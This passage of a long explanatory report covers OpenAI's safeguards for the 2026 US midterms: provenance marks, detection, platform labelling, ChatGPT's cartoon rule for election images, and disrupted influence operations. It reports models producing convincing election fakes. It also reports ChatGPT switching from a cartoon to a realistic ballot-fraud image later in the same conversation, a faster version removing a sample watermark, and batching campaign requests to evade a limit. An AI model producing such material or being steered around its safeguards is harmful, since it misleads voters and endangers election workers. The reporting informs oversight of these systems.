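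The duties do not extend to text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. OpenAI's two marks and its verification tool correspond to the first and third requirements. For the second, OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* said in August that users could ask for a visible watermark in their prompt, though people trying to pass off a picture as real will not do so.

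On 30 September California changed the law again, with immediate effect. The new act, SB 1000, removed the million-user threshold and rewrote the rules on detection and provenance, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). This brought smaller image generators under the law about a month before the midterms.

Several larger companies were not ready in August either. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 AI providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own company's generator. This group result doesn't show how OpenAI's tool ranked.

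### Whether chatbots recognise AI-generated media

Many people who doubt a picture will probably ask a chatbot about it instead of looking for a verification page. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how chatbots respond to such questions. It used AI tools to make fake election images, audio and video, then gave them to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. The fakes included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters.

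*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most of the chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. They did much better with false claims in writing. All six chatbots in that part of the study consistently declined to endorse falsehoods about subjects such as rigged voting machines.

The researchers repeated the image test after California's act took effect, and the chatbots failed again. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that most of them were not looking for the digital labels the law requires. Chatbots usually rely on visible flaws, such as odd lettering or an extra finger, and good generators now leave few of these. To find a label, a chatbot has to pass the file to a separate detector. The law requires companies to offer a detector but does not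 require their chatbots to use it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, measured a similar failure with video in January. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) gave three chatbots clips from OpenAI's Sora after someone had removed the visible watermark:

| Chatbot | Failed to identify the clip as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Grok | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 78% |

ChatGPT did poorly on clips from OpenAI's own tool. But the test took place four months before OpenAI adopted SynthID, which OpenAI has not extended to video, so the result is not evidence about the watermark on images. The Brennan Center's follow-up is more relevant to the midterms. By then OpenAI was marking its images and had a public tool that could read the marks, but a voter who asked a chatbot instead could still get a wrong answer.

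### What social media platforms do with the marks

Most voters will never check an image themselves, so the marks help them only if a platform reads the marks and shows a label. OpenAI acknowledged in the May plan that people mostly encounter AI content on social media and messaging services. It said it was "happy to partner" with social media companies that wanted to use provenance marks when deciding which civic content to recommend, but it did not name any platform that had agreed to do so.

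Three audits tested labelling by uploading AI-generated files and checking whether labels appeared. Indicator carried out the first in autumn 2025, and its article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports the second. Rijsbosch and colleagues carried out the third on 21 September 2026.

| Audit | Uploads | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, autumn 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
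| Indicator, March 2026 | more than 200 images and videos, posted to five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about 33%, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 posts on four platforms | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Labelling seems to have improved, most of all on Instagram, though the audits used different AI tools and the last one covered only 17 files. In March, OpenAI's files were labelled more often than most, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of them, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

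In the September results, Instagram and X labelled both the image and the video from OpenAI. TikTok labelled neither, although both files contained C2PA metadata, which TikTok says it reads. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested YouTube only with video, and it did not label the OpenAI clip. One image and one video are too few to rank the platforms, but they show that an intact mark doesn't guarantee a label.

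The researchers also downloaded their posts again where they could. The platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still detect the signals they check for. This finding independently supports combining C2PA with a watermark. A fact-checker who saves a ChatGPT image from a feed may still be able to trace it to OpenAI, even if the platform deleted the manifest and showed no label.

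Those uploads were a favourable test because the researchers didn't try to hide where the files came from. To see what real users encounter, they also examined 500 existing posts by hand. Among posts found with search terms such as "war", "Trump" and "politician", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. They counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. They did not establish which companies' tools had made the deepfakes they found.

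Viewers can miss AI labels. Across a larger set of posts, Instagram showed 60% of its labels directly and put the rest in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. YouTube showed 82% of its labels directly.

Under California's 2025 amendment, large platforms' own duties did not begin until January 2027, so during the midterms they were still labelling images in the United States largely by choice. Labelling only some AI content may also do some harm, as Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which it made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that was unlabelled.

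## Which election images ChatGPT will make

Watermarks and metadata help people trace an image after someone has made it. OpenAI can also act earlier, when a user asks ChatGPT for the picture. Suppose someone wants a realistic photo of a poll worker throwing ballots into a bin. ChatGPT could handle the request in three ways:

- It could refuse, so that the user gets no image.
- It could make the photo and mark it as AI-generated.
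- It could make the picture in another style, such as a cartoon.

Refusing a request does the most to prevent a convincing fake, but it also turns away satirists and teachers preparing lessons on election fraud. An invisible mark leaves a photorealistic image just as persuasive to anyone who doesn't check for it. A cartoon still gives the user the scene, and viewers can see that it isn't a photograph without any special tool, even in a screenshot.

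ChatGPT used to refuse at least some such requests. In August 2024, it declined to make an image of someone stuffing a ballot drop box, according to Michigan Public (2024). By October 2026, OpenAI had settled on having ChatGPT respond to these requests with cartoons.

### The style rule

In the October update, OpenAI said it now applied "image stylization" to requests for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. ChatGPT responds to these requests with illustrations instead of realistic pictures. The May plan had only general bans on using OpenAI's tools to interfere in elections, discourage people from voting (which OpenAI calls "demobilization") or deceive people about the origin of AI-generated content.

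The image of the poll worker with the bin falls under election interference. A picture of immigration agents at a polling place might discourage voting. ChatGPT made a cartoon when the technology site CNET asked for such a picture.

OpenAI says it wants to reduce the risk that people mistake an imagined scene for "documentary evidence", while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. OpenAI's Josh Lawson told CNET that the company wanted to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" and add "another layer of friction" for bad actors, according to Pearl's (2026) Gizmodo article, *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*.

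This reasoning is sound for most satire. A cartoon of a governor feeding ballots into a shredder can accuse the governor of undermining elections without anyone mistaking it for a photo of a real event, while a false report of fraud usually depends on that mistake. The rule still hinders some legitimate uses, such as an election office making realistic pictures to train its poll workers.

Fake evidence of fraud can also do harm without changing any votes. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI is part of the cause. A realistic image of a poll worker destroying ballots could put a real person in danger.

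OpenAI has not documented how ChatGPT recognises these requests or whether the rule also covers edits to real photos that users upload. It gave no start date for the rule.

### Tests before and after the rule

Most of the evidence on ChatGPT's election images in 2026 comes from five tests.

| Test | Date (2026) | Style rule in force? | Subject | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan Center, first run | February–August | no | voting and election officials | made occasional realistic fakes |
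| Brennan Center, second run | October, published 22 October | probably | the same | made cartoons |
| CNET | October | yes | agents at a polling place | made a cartoon and kept to it |
| Pearl | published 27 October | yes | ballot fraud | made a cartoon, then a realistic image |
| NewsGuard | published by 28 October | probably | candidates | made images supporting false claims in 80% of attempts |

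In its first run, the Brennan Center asked six image generators for deceptive election material, such as an image of a fictional raid on a voter registration drive. All six produced convincing fakes. *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026), an essay published in September, describes how easily people could get around the safeguards of six AI models. Norden also co-wrote the Brennan Center's study, so the essay is probably not independent evidence.

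ChatGPT's answers in the first run depended partly on which version the researchers used. When they asked for a fake memo from the Department of Homeland Security, one version offered only a copy with a visible "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark and refused to remove the watermark. The faster version, which anyone could have used instead, did remove it.

The researchers repeated the requests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one of the companies, OpenAI, had made real safety improvements. Ahmed wrote that ChatGPT now consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. The two versions still responded differently to the memo request. The fast one drew a cartoon and the slower one refused, so neither produced a document that could pass as real.

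Two of the other generators had got worse. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini's images had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). They still carried an invisible watermark. The remaining three generators had changed little.

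Ahmed and Doyle published their results two days after the October update, and they may have run some of the tests before it. But ChatGPT behaved as the rule describes, so OpenAI had probably already put the rule into effect. None of the other five generators improved on the same requests, which suggests that ChatGPT changed because of something OpenAI did, not because image generators in general had improved.

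OpenAI probably did more than fix the examples from the Brennan Center's first run, which the center had described publicly in August, because journalists at CNET and Gizmodo made up their own requests and also got cartoons at first.

Ahmed said ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes in the first run and consistently made cartoons in October, but did not give a rate for either. None of these tests measured how many voters saw or believed such images.

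### Keeping to the cartoon

ChatGPT kept to the cartoon style for the rest of its conversation with CNET's reporter, but in Pearl's conversation it first drew a cartoon of ballot fraud and later produced a realistic version. Pearl thought the realistic image looked "a bit staged" but was plausible enough to watermark before publishing.

Each reporter described a single exchange, and ChatGPT can respond differently to similar requests, so the two results don't show how often the style fails. They do suggest that the rule works better on a first request than on follow-up requests. This matters because someone trying to deceive voters will probably not stop at the first cartoon.

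Pearl called the rule a "genuinely intriguing" attempt at a compromise between free speech and safety, but judged OpenAI's layer of friction to be "rather thin". Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment at night and had received no reply when it published the article early the next morning. Lawson's remarks to CNET are a partial answer, since OpenAI had promised friction and not a complete barrier, but friction that disappears within one conversation adds very little.

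Gemini refused Pearl's request, which was the safer response in this case. But the refusal is weak evidence that Gemini is stricter in general, because the Brennan Center found in the same month that Gemini had made convincing fakes easier to create.

The Brennan Center also found that some generators made most of the requested scene but quietly left out the incriminating detail, instead of refusing or changing the style. Runway, for example, replaced mail ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers easily reversed that change, and Ahmed suggested that refusing outright may sometimes be best.

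The argument for refusing is strongest for fake official documents, because a fake federal memo deceives people almost entirely by looking genuine, and a satirist loses little if ChatGPT won't make one. The argument is weaker for a scene like the poll worker with the bin, which a cartoonist might well want to draw.

### Images of real politicians

Neither the May plan nor the October update bans realistic images of politicians. OpenAI used to have such a ban. In January 2024 it announced that its image generator, DALL·E, would decline requests for images "of real people, including candidates" (quoted in Kayser-Bril, *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*). ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before that year's election.

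OpenAI later loosened its restrictions. When it released its 4o image generator in March 2025, it stopped blocking images of adult public figures.

OpenAI's two election texts limit how people use pictures of politicians. OpenAI bans mass-produced images for or against a candidate and deception about the origin of AI-generated content. A user who asks for one realistic picture of a senator may be making a joke, illustrating an article or preparing a smear, and ChatGPT often cannot determine which.

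OpenAI's new image generator produced images advancing false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of NewsGuard's attempts, according to the French version of NewsGuard's report, *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026).

NewsGuard's results are consistent with the Brennan Center's finding that OpenAI had improved. The Brennan Center requested images about voting and the officials who run it, which the style rule covers, while NewsGuard requested images about candidates, whom the rule does not mention. ChatGPT could follow the rule for the poll worker with the bin and still make a realistic picture of a candidate taking a bribe. For the same reason, it matters little whether NewsGuard ran its test just before or just after the rule took effect.

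In an earlier NewsGuard test with 20 prompts based on false stories in the news, OpenAI's DALL-E made such images only twice (10%). Musk's Grok made them 16 times (80%), the same rate as OpenAI's new generator. The prompts differed, so OpenAI's 10% and 80% rates are only roughly comparable. If NewsGuard again used about 20 prompts, the new generator's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, still much higher than 10%. OpenAI's decision to allow more pictures of public figures probably explains some of the increase.

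Since 2024, the main weakness has shifted from images about voting to false images of candidates. In March of that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tested 40 prompts on four image generators, including ChatGPT, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. All four had weak safeguards for images about voting, but only some made false images of candidates. By late October 2026, ChatGPT had a specific safeguard for scenes about voting but was producing false images of candidates most of the time.

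### Three hard cases

The style rule does not apply to a satirical cartoon of a candidate as a puppet with an oil company pulling the strings, because the cartoon does not show election interference or discourage people from voting. The rule would make no difference anyway, since the picture is already a cartoon. If a campaign ordered hundreds of versions to send to voters, OpenAI's ban on mass-produced campaign messages would apply.

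A realistic picture of a long queue outside a polling place is harder to classify. Queues are an ordinary part of elections, and a newsletter might use the image to illustrate an article about high turnout. Someone else could post the same image on election day with the caption "Four-hour wait at Lincoln School, don't bother", and the rule is supposed to reduce the risk of such posts. But ChatGPT receives only the request, and the user can add the caption later.

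OpenAI's wording, "may discourage voting", could cover any image of a long queue. ChatGPT would then needlessly give the newsletter a cartoon. But if it applied the rule only to requests that mention keeping people away, someone who hid that purpose would get the realistic image. OpenAI has not published examples showing which images the rule covers, and none of the five tests is known to have included a plain queue. The broad reading seems better in the last weeks before an election, since a cartoon queue would be good enough for most newsletters.

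The third case is a realistic image of a candidate accepting an envelope of cash in a meeting that never took place. It could do more damage than the other two, and the style rule probably doesn't cover it. OpenAI's update pairs "election interference" with discouraging people from voting, which suggests the phrase means interference with voting or counting rather than any lie about a candidate. NewsGuard's result fits this narrower reading.

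Passing off the bribery picture as real would still violate OpenAI's ban on deceiving people about the origin of AI-generated content. OpenAI can suspend the account of someone who does that, but by then other people may be sharing the image. The style rule applies before an image is made, so its absence matters most here.

The rule covers false claims of election fraud. EconoTimes reported that NewsGuard had counted 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, 14 of which alleged fraud. NewsGuard did not establish that all of the claims were AI-generated.

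### Whether a cartoon can still mislead

A cartoon is poor evidence that something happened, but it can still carry a false statement. A drawing of a ballot box with the words "Vote on Wednesday 4 November" would mislead as well as a photograph would, because the error is in the text. OpenAI accounts for this in its October update, which states that its bans on interference and demobilization also apply to cartoons. ChatGPT's refusal to write the false date protects voters from such an image, whatever its style.

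Drawings can also give a false impression of a real event. Newspapers use sketches to report on trials where cameras are not allowed, and readers rightly take them as accounts of what happened. A cartoon of immigration agents outside a named polling place, posted with the words "this is happening now", could frighten some voters away even if nobody mistook it for a photo. It would probably frighten away fewer than a realistic image would, since people tend to expect photographs of a dramatic event in a public place.

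Many political images can make their point without looking real. Fortune (2024) described that year's AI images as more absurd than deceptive, citing examples such as Donald Trump riding a cat and Kamala Harris in communist dress. Viewers could understand the message about Harris's politics without believing she had worn the outfit. OpenAI deliberately left such images outside the style rule.

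## Banned uses: campaign messaging, voter deterrence and covert influence

OpenAI also has rules about what people may use ChatGPT for, and they cover text, images and video alike. In its May plan and October update, OpenAI prohibited five things that bear on elections:

- Election interference. Neither text defines the term, but telling voters that their polling place has closed when it is open would be a plain case.
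- Demobilization, or discouraging people from voting. Someone might text one party's supporters that their candidate has already lost.
- Deception about the origin of AI-generated content, such as posting comments written by ChatGPT under the names of invented citizens.
- Scaled campaign messaging, which is OpenAI's term for mass-produced content for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.
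- Political advertisements in ChatGPT.

The bans on campaign messaging and advertisements are broader than the others because they also cover truthful material that a campaign publishes under its own name. OpenAI said in May that it was keeping the messaging ban while the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies worked out norms for AI in politics.

Demobilization is easy to confuse with negative campaigning, but it aims to discourage people from voting at all ("Don't bother voting") rather than from voting for a particular candidate ("Don't vote for Smith"). OpenAI wants people to be able to explore and discuss political issues, so a student who asks for the best arguments for abstaining should presumably get them. Sending those arguments to thousands of voters in one district would be demobilization, even if the sender believed them.

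The advertising rule is new because ChatGPT only began showing advertisements to some users in 2026, as Bernard noted in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026), an article for Tech Policy Press. In May OpenAI said it would not accept political advertisements "this cycle", and in October it said the ban continued, without mentioning an end date. The ban covers only advertising space in ChatGPT. If a campaign uses ChatGPT to write a television advertisement, only the rule on scaled messaging could prohibit this. OpenAI's election texts don't define a political advertisement, so the ban might not cover one that attacks a planned data center without naming a candidate.

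### Where "scaled" messaging begins

OpenAI allows campaigns to use its tools for what it calls "responsible, human-directed work", including internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation, compliance and administrative tasks. It has not said how many messages count as "scaled", and work can be both scaled and human-directed, since one person can direct the production of thousands of messages.

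A campaign worker who asks ChatGPT to draft a speech, rewrites it and hands it to the candidate seems to be doing everyday writing, even though the speech argues for a candidate and may reach thousands of people. Audience size therefore can't be what makes messaging scaled. The amount of material ChatGPT produces is probably a better guide.

By that measure, 500 variants of a fundraising email are not allowed. Bernard presumes that OpenAI was responding to concerns such as microtargeting, in which a campaign tailors its message to small groups of voters, making it hard for journalists and opponents to find out what the campaign is telling people. Few campaigns would carefully read all 500 emails, which would take more than eight hours at one a minute, even if they argued that staff approval of every version made the work human-directed. OpenAI would probably allow three versions written to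 test a subject line, since that is ordinary office work. It is unclear where the limit lies between three and 500.

A campaign should be allowed to have a leaflet translated, even if it prints 100,000 copies. OpenAI expressly permits translation, and a person has already decided what the leaflet says, although the ban on creating scaled campaign messaging could cover it if read literally. This reasoning would no longer hold if the campaign asked for a different promise in each language.

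A chatbot that tries to win voters over is the clearest violation of the four. It writes a new message for every voter, and nobody at the campaign reads a reply before the voter does. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026), a guest contributor's article published by the Brennan Center, warns that voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. A bot that only gives rally times is a harder case because it doesn't argue for anyone. OpenAI's 2024 rules were simpler on this point because they barred developers from building any campaigning applications.

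Any numerical limit would also be easy to get around. A campaign could ask ChatGPT for 5 openings, 10 middle paragraphs and 10 endings, then use ordinary mailing software to combine these 25 pieces into 500 different emails (5 × 10 × 10). Each request would look like everyday writing, and OpenAI would not see the finished emails.

### A stricter rule in the usage policies

OpenAI's general usage policies, which apply to all its users, seem to forbid even the speech. Bernard pointed out that they ban "any use for ... political campaigning". The May plan, by contrast, allows campaigns to do human-directed work. Bernard was quoting the June version of the policies, which OpenAI may have reworded since.

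OpenAI said in the May plan that the permitted tasks "are allowed under our usage policies". This is true only if "political campaigning" means something narrower in the policies than in ordinary English, perhaps something close to scaled messaging. OpenAI repeated the permission in the October update without mentioning the stricter wording.

In practice, a campaign that drafts a speech with ChatGPT is unlikely to get into trouble, because OpenAI has twice said publicly that such work is allowed. But a cautious campaign whose lawyer reads only the policies might avoid tools that its opponent uses freely. The policies also give OpenAI grounds to suspend almost any campaign's account, and a losing candidate could easily see a suspension as partisan. Adding the May plan's list of permitted tasks to the policies would fix both problems.

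### How campaigns used AI in 2026

Republicans adopted AI faster than Democrats. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republican strategists were using AI to simulate voters' reactions to events such as the Iran war, track public opinion on social media, and make cartoonish images of opponents. One operative expected AI agents to phone voters and try to persuade them to back Republican candidates. Many Democratic operatives were wary, partly because of privacy risks.

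OpenAI's rules would allow some of these uses and ban others. Simulating voters is a form of planning, which OpenAI allows. A single cartoon of an opponent is probably acceptable too, but hundreds would be scaled messaging, which is banned. OpenAI specified in its October update that the ban includes images and video. Telephone agents that argue for a candidate would break the rule in the same way as the persuasive chatbot.

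By the midterms, Bayar was describing campaigns' use of chatbots as a growing practice. It is unclear how much of this work ran on OpenAI's models. A campaign can also build a persuasive chatbot on another company's model, or on an open-weight model run on its own computers. OpenAI's ban therefore limits what its own products contribute to campaigning, but probably has much less effect on how many automated messages voters receive.

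### How OpenAI finds misuse

OpenAI said in its May plan that its Intelligence and Investigations, Safety, Security, and Integrity teams look for misuse. It said they work with privacy safeguards and "clear review processes", but did not describe either. When they confirm abuse, the company can restrict or close the account.

OpenAI's threat reports show how its investigations work. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, so operators there connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. Many people use VPNs for privacy, so investigators also look at what the accounts ask for. In several 2026 cases, users wrote in Chinese or Russian and asked for English comments that would pass as written by locals. Investigators then searched social media for posts that matched ChatGPT's output, which led them to the fake accounts and sometimes to a larger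 network.

Some operators also revealed their aims and methods by having ChatGPT write or polish reports to their superiors. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said the Russians in one case had tried to use AI as a shortcut and "it helped get them caught".

ChatGPT sometimes refuses a request. It would not write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", for one of the Chinese groups, but it gave the same accounts comments and comic strips on other subjects. Refusals can't replace investigations, because a request for a comic about electricity prices looks harmless until someone connects it to a network of fake accounts.

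### The 2026 influence operations

Between June and October, OpenAI exposed five covert influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. It rated their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he became OpenAI's principal investigator for such cases. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform, and nobody outside its own network spreads it. In Category 3, it appears on several platforms and real users begin to pick it up. In Category 4, it has reached other media, such as news outlets, and in Category 5, politicians or celebrities have amplified it. A Category 6 operation provokes a policy response or calls for violence.

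| Operation | Exposed | Likely origin | Main subjects | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" | June | China | US data centers, tariffs and technology policy | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | August | Russia | Ukraine and Western governments | low 3 |
| "Dark Clark" | October | Russia | Ukraine and Latin American politics | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines" | October | Iran | the US–Iran war, and US politics to a lesser degree | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

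#### Two groups in China

The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked on a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). They posed as Americans and complained that data centers were driving up household electricity bills. Fake accounts on X posted a set of comics about a power grid operator's auctions alongside links to genuine news stories. The group also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and for help with a report on building believable Facebook accounts and keeping backups in case Facebook closed them.

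"Tech and Tariffs" produced short comments and cartoons that criticised American trade policy. Its operators told ChatGPT to show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for groups that flood a platform with comments. The operators' vocabulary pointed to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not identify the institution.

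Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no reaction. Nimmo told reporters that the operation had not created the debate about data centers, which "existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. Axios cited a recent poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centers in their area and 40% supported them.

OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it depends on data centers and says the second group was linked to X accounts that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT users' data. A report that ties criticism of the industry to China could make sincere local opponents look suspect. OpenAI acknowledged that the public's concerns were real and that the operation didn't appear to have shifted opinion. The link between the second group and the false leak claims is weaker than the rest of the case. It rests mainly on accounts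 that reposted each other or reacted to the same post, and none of the leak claims appears to have been generated with OpenAI's models.

#### The International Burke Institute

In August, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked that were credited to the institute's experts were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science.

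ChatGPT played a small part in the operation. The operators used it to write posts promoting the institute on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They did not use it for the website's articles. One of those articles was probably machine-translated, since it described a German governing coalition with the Slavic word for "traffic light" instead of the German or English term.

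Most of the social media posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI could not work out how the operators in Russia were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

Outsiders have confirmed parts of this account. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt found that the institute's list included at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. UNICEF also denied being a partner. After OpenAI shared information, Meta acted against related accounts on Facebook and Instagram, and found that the operators had tried to place invented research papers on real academic sites. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed Le Monde's coverage of OpenAI's findings but did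 not address UNICEF's denial.

#### Iran's invented journalists

OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, covered an operation from Iran and another from Russia. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared under the false names in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The total includes republished pieces, so the operators may have written fewer. The fake bylines don't establish that the stories were false.

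One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, but the number of people who read the articles is unknown. NPR identified Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor as two of the places that published them. On Daily Kos, a progressive American site, they appeared in the community section, where anyone can post without staff review. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, had run at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to NBC News.

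The same operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. This contrast fits a pattern OpenAI sees in the 30 influence operations it has exposed since 2024. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. AI may have helped most with getting material into these outlets. Linvill told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would accept.

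OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm that runs influence campaigns for hire, but could not identify the firm. The articles had been appearing for about 15 months when OpenAI announced the ban, though the operators may not have used ChatGPT for all of that time.

#### Russia's operation in Latin America

OpenAI gave "Dark Clark" the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted. The operators ran a fake research platform in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to make some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk.

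The Category 5 rating comes from a chain of events that began in Peru:

1. In May, according to the operators' own reports, they posed as a regional education authority and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile.
2. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one school had held such an event.
3. A Polish news site picked up the story.
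4. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament reacted by suggesting that Poland should refuse entry to people who support Bandera.

A reaction from one politician is enough for Category 5, regardless of how many people saw the story or changed their minds about Ukraine. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The school event and the Polish reaction are on public record, but the claim that the Russian operators caused them depends partly on the operators' own reports.

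### Whether any of them targeted an election

OpenAI did not say that the Chinese groups or the Burke Institute targeted the midterms or any other election. The Iranian articles were mainly about the war and only secondarily about American politics. "Dark Clark" came closest to electoral politics, because some of its work seemed designed to influence domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. NPR, Antoniuk and Bot Mutiny don't mention a particular vote in either country.

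Election content is hard to separate from other political content, since complaints about electricity prices and tariffs can hurt a governing party in an election year without mentioning a candidate. The distinction makes little difference to OpenAI's enforcement, because the operators had hidden who they were, which was reason enough to ban them. An American campaign that openly signed 500 AI-written emails would break the rule on scaled messaging even though it deceived no one about who was behind them.

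In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI found operations aimed at elections. Its *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes an Iranian group that used ChatGPT to write about the US and British elections. The group published articles on five websites and posted comments through more than a dozen fake personas on X.

The lack of a similar case before the midterms is mildly reassuring, but similar operations may have gone unreported. OpenAI's October report came out 26 days before the vote, so it could not cover the final weeks. Operators may also have moved to models that OpenAI can't monitor. OpenAI reported that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese open-weight models, which the operators run themselves. Even a full count of the operations would leave their effect uncertain. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concluded that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality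 of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they change public opinion remains an open question.

### The Election Operations Center

In late October, OpenAI opened its Election Operations Center, which the press called a "war room". Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, called such rooms "an old playbook". Facebook had opened one before the 2018 midterms.

OpenAI has not published a staff list or a headcount. WPXI reported that OpenAI's Josh Lawson told Politico the center was "bringing our teams together" to respond quickly to problems and enforce the company's policies, so the staff were probably existing employees, including some from the teams named in the May plan. Putting them together makes responses faster. If ChatGPT started giving voters in one county the wrong polling place at noon on election day, a correction the next morning would come after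 the polls had closed.

The center watched for the spread of misinformation as well as misuse of OpenAI's tools. Lawson told NBC News that it also helped users get reliable information about when, where and how to vote. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that the center aimed to stop users from breaking the rules and to keep the models from "acting in a rogue way."

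No public account has surfaced of what the center found, how many accounts it closed or whether it corrected any answers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether there was little misuse on election day or the center missed most of it. A count of closed accounts would not resolve this without an estimate of how many other abusive accounts went unnoticed.

The same problem affects most of the evidence on enforcement, because only OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to do. Journalists and other companies can check the public parts of an influence operation, as they did with the Burke Institute and the Iranian articles, but they cannot check what OpenAI missed. Brandt argues that AI companies should report on such operations as regularly as social media companies do, which would at least give researchers more leads.

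There is even less evidence about the ban on scaled campaign messaging. All five operations that OpenAI exposed between June and October were foreign, and none involved an American campaign breaking that rule. Neither the May plan nor the October update gives enforcement figures. Outsiders could test part of the rule by asking ChatGPT for 500 versions of a candidate's fundraising email, first in one request and then in small batches, and recording when it refuses. Nobody appears to have published such a test before the midterms.

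## Political neutrality in ChatGPT's answers

In its May plan, OpenAI committed to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". It also said the model should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people in a particular direction. The October update does not mention neutrality.

### What "objective by default" means

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the company's rules for how its models should behave. The October 2025 version bars them from steering users towards the models' own agenda. On contested moral and political questions, the models should present the strongest arguments for each significant view and take no side.

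One of OpenAI's examples is "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" Its model answer covers revenue and fairness, then the risk that investment falls or rich people move away, without endorsing either position.

Neutrality is only the default, and users can change it. Someone who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get a case for taxes. A one-sided answer breaks the rule only if the user didn't ask for one. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also change the default, for instance by instructing a model to argue against affirmative action, and their customers may not know they have done so.

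OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where other companies' customisations must not introduce bias that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Personalisation, which adapts answers to what ChatGPT has learned about a user, should not override the objectivity rule.

### What neutrality does not guarantee

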